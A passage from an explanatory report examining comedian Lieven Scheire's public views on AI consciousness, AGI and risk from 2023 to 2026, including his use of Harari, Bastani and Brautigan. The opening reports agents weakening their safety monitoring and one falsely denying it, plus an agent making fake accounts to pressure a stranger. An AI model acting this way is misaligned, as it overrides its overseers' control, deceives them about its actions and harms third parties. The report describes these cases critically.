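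The other incident involved OpenAI's own agents. In October the company described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. An agent that reads an instruction too broadly isn't necessarily trying to escape oversight, although the false denial is harder to explain as a misreading.

Neither incident gives any reason to think that software has instinctive aggression, so they don't contradict Scheire's claim about evolved drives. They fit less well with his picture of software that isn't "secretly plotting its next move". Making fake accounts to pressure a stranger is a kind of plotting, and a false denial hides something from the people in charge, whether or not the system is conscious. No agent in these cases resisted being switched off. Weakening the monitoring comes closest, because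 people who can't see what an agent is doing don't know when to switch it off.

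## Whom does he cite, and has his view changed since 2023?

Scheire names few people when he talks about AI. He quotes the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari on its dangers, but the line is much milder than what Harari has said since 2023. Scheire's doubt that computers will think like people seems to go back at least to early 2023. It's unclear whether his views on consciousness or danger have changed, because all the statements found in his own words date from 2026.

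### Harari and human stupidity

The What's On interviewer said Scheire quotes Harari in his show as saying, "I'm not afraid of artificial intelligence, but of human stupidity." Scheire didn't dispute this or discuss the line.

A Dutch-language search for the line found no book or talk in which Harari says it, so it may be a paraphrase. It resembles his warning in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018) that if people invest too much in AI and too little in developing their own minds, AI may only give more power to human stupidity. On that view, the danger lies mainly in the people who use AI.

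From 2023 Harari sounded far more worried about AI itself. He signed the open letter that asked laboratories for a six-month pause. In April he argued in The Economist that AI had "hacked" the operating system of human civilisation, by which he meant language, which laws, religions and money are made of. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* quotes some of his examples. He asked readers to imagine tools that could mass-produce political content, fake news and "scriptures for new cults" in the 2024 American presidential race. He said people had apparently written all the anonymous messages that QAnon followers studied, but an AI system could write the next ones.

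At the CogX festival in September 2023, Harari warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and that this alien threat was coming from California instead of outer space (Taylor, 2023, *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat*). He used the same image in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus* (2024), where he described AI as an alien agent and not a tool.

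If AI is only a tool, it does harm through whoever uses it, and fearing it means fearing people. An agent makes some of the decisions itself. One of Harari's examples in *Nexus* is Facebook in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. The company wanted people to spend more time on the site. Its algorithms learned that outrage kept users there, and so spread hateful posts about the Rohingya minority. The managers who set the goal were careless, but the algorithms chose which posts to spread.

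Harari still worries about human stupidity, but he is afraid of AI too. Anyone who heard only the line from the show would misunderstand his position, though Scheire may well explain the rest on stage. The two men also agree on less than the quotation suggests. Scheire reassures people that AI is software and not a conscious mastermind, while Harari warns that a system can pursue a goal and do great damage without feeling anything.

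### Luxury communism and loving grace

The English advertisement on Lieven Scheire's website borrows two more phrases when it describes a possible utopia as "Fully Automated Luxury Communism, all watched over by machines of loving grace".

*Fully Automated Luxury Communism* is a 2019 manifesto by the British writer Aaron Bastani, who argues that automation, cheap solar power and other new technologies could give everybody a life of plenty under a different economic system. The rest comes from *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, a 1967 poem by the American writer Richard Brautigan, who imagines a "cybernetic meadow" where animals and computers live in harmony and people are free from work. Readers disagree about whether he was being ironic. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the advertisement also includes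 "all watched over by", which appears only in Brautigan's title.

Neither reference reveals much about what Scheire himself expects. The advertisement attributes the utopia to "some" people and adds that it is far from certain. The Dutch version that Nieuwe Mensen Leren Kennen carried in January 2023 mentions neither Bastani nor Brautigan and instead uses "luilekkerland", the Dutch name for a mythical land where food is free and nobody works. Whoever wrote the English text may simply have wanted something equally colourful.

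Scheire himself made much more modest claims about automation to What's On. He called AI the "loom" of knowledge work. Weaving machines made production more efficient and set off massive protests, he said, yet manual labour hasn't disappeared. If AI really makes work much more efficient, he said, people could move towards a four-day week.

### Who else comes up

In the June 2026 keynote, Scheire credited the American computer scientist John McCarthy with first using the words "artificial intelligence" at the start of the Dartmouth summer project on 18 June 1956. McCarthy and three colleagues had already used the term in their 1955 proposal for the project. Scheire referred the developers to the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown for the mathematics of how a network learns.

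Scheire spent more time on Ben Hamm, an American engineer whose cat kept bringing home dead birds. According to Tessl's transcript, Hamm labelled a few hundred pictures of the cat with prey and a few thousand without, and trained software to tell them apart. His cat flap now locks when the cat is carrying something, and the system makes a donation to bird protection. Hamm's project is a good example of pattern recognition, but it doesn't show what happens when AI becomes much more capable.

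Five people are especially prominent in the debate about existential risk:

- Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023.
- Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014).
- Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

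Scheire doesn't mention Hinton, Bostrom, Tegmark, Russell or Yudkowsky in the What's On interview or the keynote. In the keynote he joked about AI winning the Nobel Prize in physics but didn't name Hinton, who shared the prize. Web searches for Nerdland together with Hinton or Bostrom also found nothing by Scheire. There was no such search for Tegmark, Russell or Yudkowsky, so the evidence that he doesn't cite them is weaker.

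He may still have read all five, since comedians have little reason to cite sources and Scheire was running out of time in London. But he hasn't indicated which arguments for AI risk he knows or which he would reject. When he told What's On that people "completely misjudge" the risks, he could have meant Hinton or only people who get their ideas about AI from films.

The international podcast guests he listed for What's On were the comedian Dara Ó Briain, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the cartoonist Randall Munroe and the biographer Walter Isaacson. None of them is an AI researcher, so the list doesn't help much in identifying whom he cites on AI risk.

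### The record from 2023 to 2026

The most useful dated texts are below. The last column matters most, because an advertisement is weak evidence of what a performer believes.

| Date | Text | What it contains | Whose words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2023 | Dutch advertisement for the show | Computers that think like us are a long way off and may never come | Unsigned publicity |
| July 2024 | Blurb of the English book | Readers may be "fascinated, worried, or a bit of both" | The publisher |
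| By November 2024 | Description of *The Somethingist* | Questions about consciousness and AI minds | The podcast's makers |
| Early 2026 | What's On interview | Language models have no consciousness, and people misjudge the risks | Scheire |
| March 2026 | English advertisement for the UK tour | Computers that think like us don't exist yet and may never come | Unsigned publicity |
| June 2026 | Keynote in London | He is not sure that AI will lead to AGI | Scheire, in a machine transcript |

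Scheire may have written or approved some of the publicity himself. But its purpose was to sell tickets and books, and nobody could ask follow-up questions.

The book would be a much better source than its blurb. The Dutch edition dates from November 2023, although Apple's bookshop lists the e-book under 2024, and the English edition followed in July. A chapter on the future or on dangers would show what Scheire thought soon after the first wave of headlines about extinction. In the blurb, the publisher only raises questions, asking how AI will reshape the world and "do we get a say in that?" None of the texts from before 2025 comes closer to discussing human control, though the question seems to be about the public's influence over the technology, not about an AI system that escapes.

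Flemish journalists probably asked him about this at the time, since his website quotes praise for the show from the newspaper De Morgen and a four-star review in Focus Knack. A few Dutch web and news searches found no interview with him about AI, but it is more likely that the searches missed one than that he never gave one.

The Nerdland podcast could fill much of that gap. Microsoft's search assistant answers questions about the podcast in any language, so it could at least help someone find the episodes about Hinton or AGI.

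The joke about superintelligence as a "big if" reflects the view of Scheire's podcast colleague Jeroen Baert, not Scheire's. It comes from the announcement of Baert's new show about "artificial (un)intelligence", *Bedankt voor uw data* ("Thank you for your data"). Baert's website gave the show's premiere date as 23 October 2026. According to the announcement, he is a bit tired of five years of AI and wants to strip away the hype. Scheire's publicity, by contrast, presents AI as "the new superhero of technology".

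### Human-like thinking and AGI

The Dutch and English versions of the advertisement differ slightly on whether computers can think like us. The Dutch answer is "nog lang niet en misschien wel nooit" ("not for a long time yet, and maybe never"), while the English answer is "No, not yet, and maybe they never will". The Lichfield Garrick theatre still used the English version for the UK tour in March 2026.

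A loose translation explains the shift from "not for a long time" in the Dutch text of 2023 to "not yet" in the English one better than a change of mind as AI improved. In February 2026, when the English text was on sale, Scheire told the student journalist Narkunaite that AI was still "very far" from overtaking purely human tasks, which is closer to the Dutch wording.

His use of the word "still" also suggests continuity in his views. In the keynote he said he was "still convinced" that neural networks don't think and reason like a human being, and later that he was "still convinced" that language models only imitate language. He doesn't say how long he has thought so, but he had told the same audience that he'd been explaining AI around Belgium for three years.

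Scheire has used the definition behind this view since at least 2024. In 2026 he described AI in one sentence as a new kind of software that is good at recognising patterns, and the subtitle of his 2024 English book already included "new kind of software".

His views on AGI are harder to compare, because neither the advertisement nor the blurb mentions it. A computer that thinks "just like us" isn't quite the same thing, since a system could do everything people do in a very different way. Scheire may have started talking about AGI after 2023, or whoever wrote the publicity may have avoided a term that few theatregoers knew.

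Both versions of the advertisement list *understanding* human language among the new abilities of computers, but in June 2026 Scheire said he was convinced that a language model has no idea what a cat is. He may have come to think that producing good sentences doesn't require understanding. But the English text was still being used to sell tickets three months before the keynote, so "understanding" more likely just meant that a phone can respond to a spoken command.

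### Consciousness

Global's description of *The Somethingist* suggests that Scheire talked about consciousness in 2024. It lists the topics as what consciousness is, whether you are the same person you were five seconds ago, whether an AI mind could replicate yours, and whether the universe is a simulation, but it doesn't include his answers.

So we have nothing to compare with his 2026 statement that language models have no consciousness. He may have said the same on the podcast, or he may have been more open to the idea that they are conscious. The episode is also a good place to look for a mention of Bostrom, who made the best-known argument that we might be living in a simulation, although the description doesn't name him.

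### Danger

At first sight, Scheire seems to have grown more worried. The January 2023 advertisement is entirely cheerful, the 2024 blurb allows for worry, and in 2026 he talked about military drones and a disaster nobody sees coming.

The English advertisement undermines that reading. In it, AI may soon be your "new friend, butler, advisor, psychologist, personal trainer or guardian angel", and there is no mention of weapons or disasters. Yet this text was on Scheire's website and in theatre programmes in the same months as his What's On interview. If his publicity could be cheerful while he had those worries in 2026, the same could have been true in 2023.

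The advertisement does touch on handing decisions to machines, but more lightly. Readers learn that they already obey AI systems when they listen to Spotify, follow a route from the navigation app Waze or let a filter remove their spam. The answer to whether judges will ever ask AI for advice on sentencing is "Some already do." The joke works because the everyday examples are harmless, but a defendant can't ignore a sentence the way a listener can skip a song.
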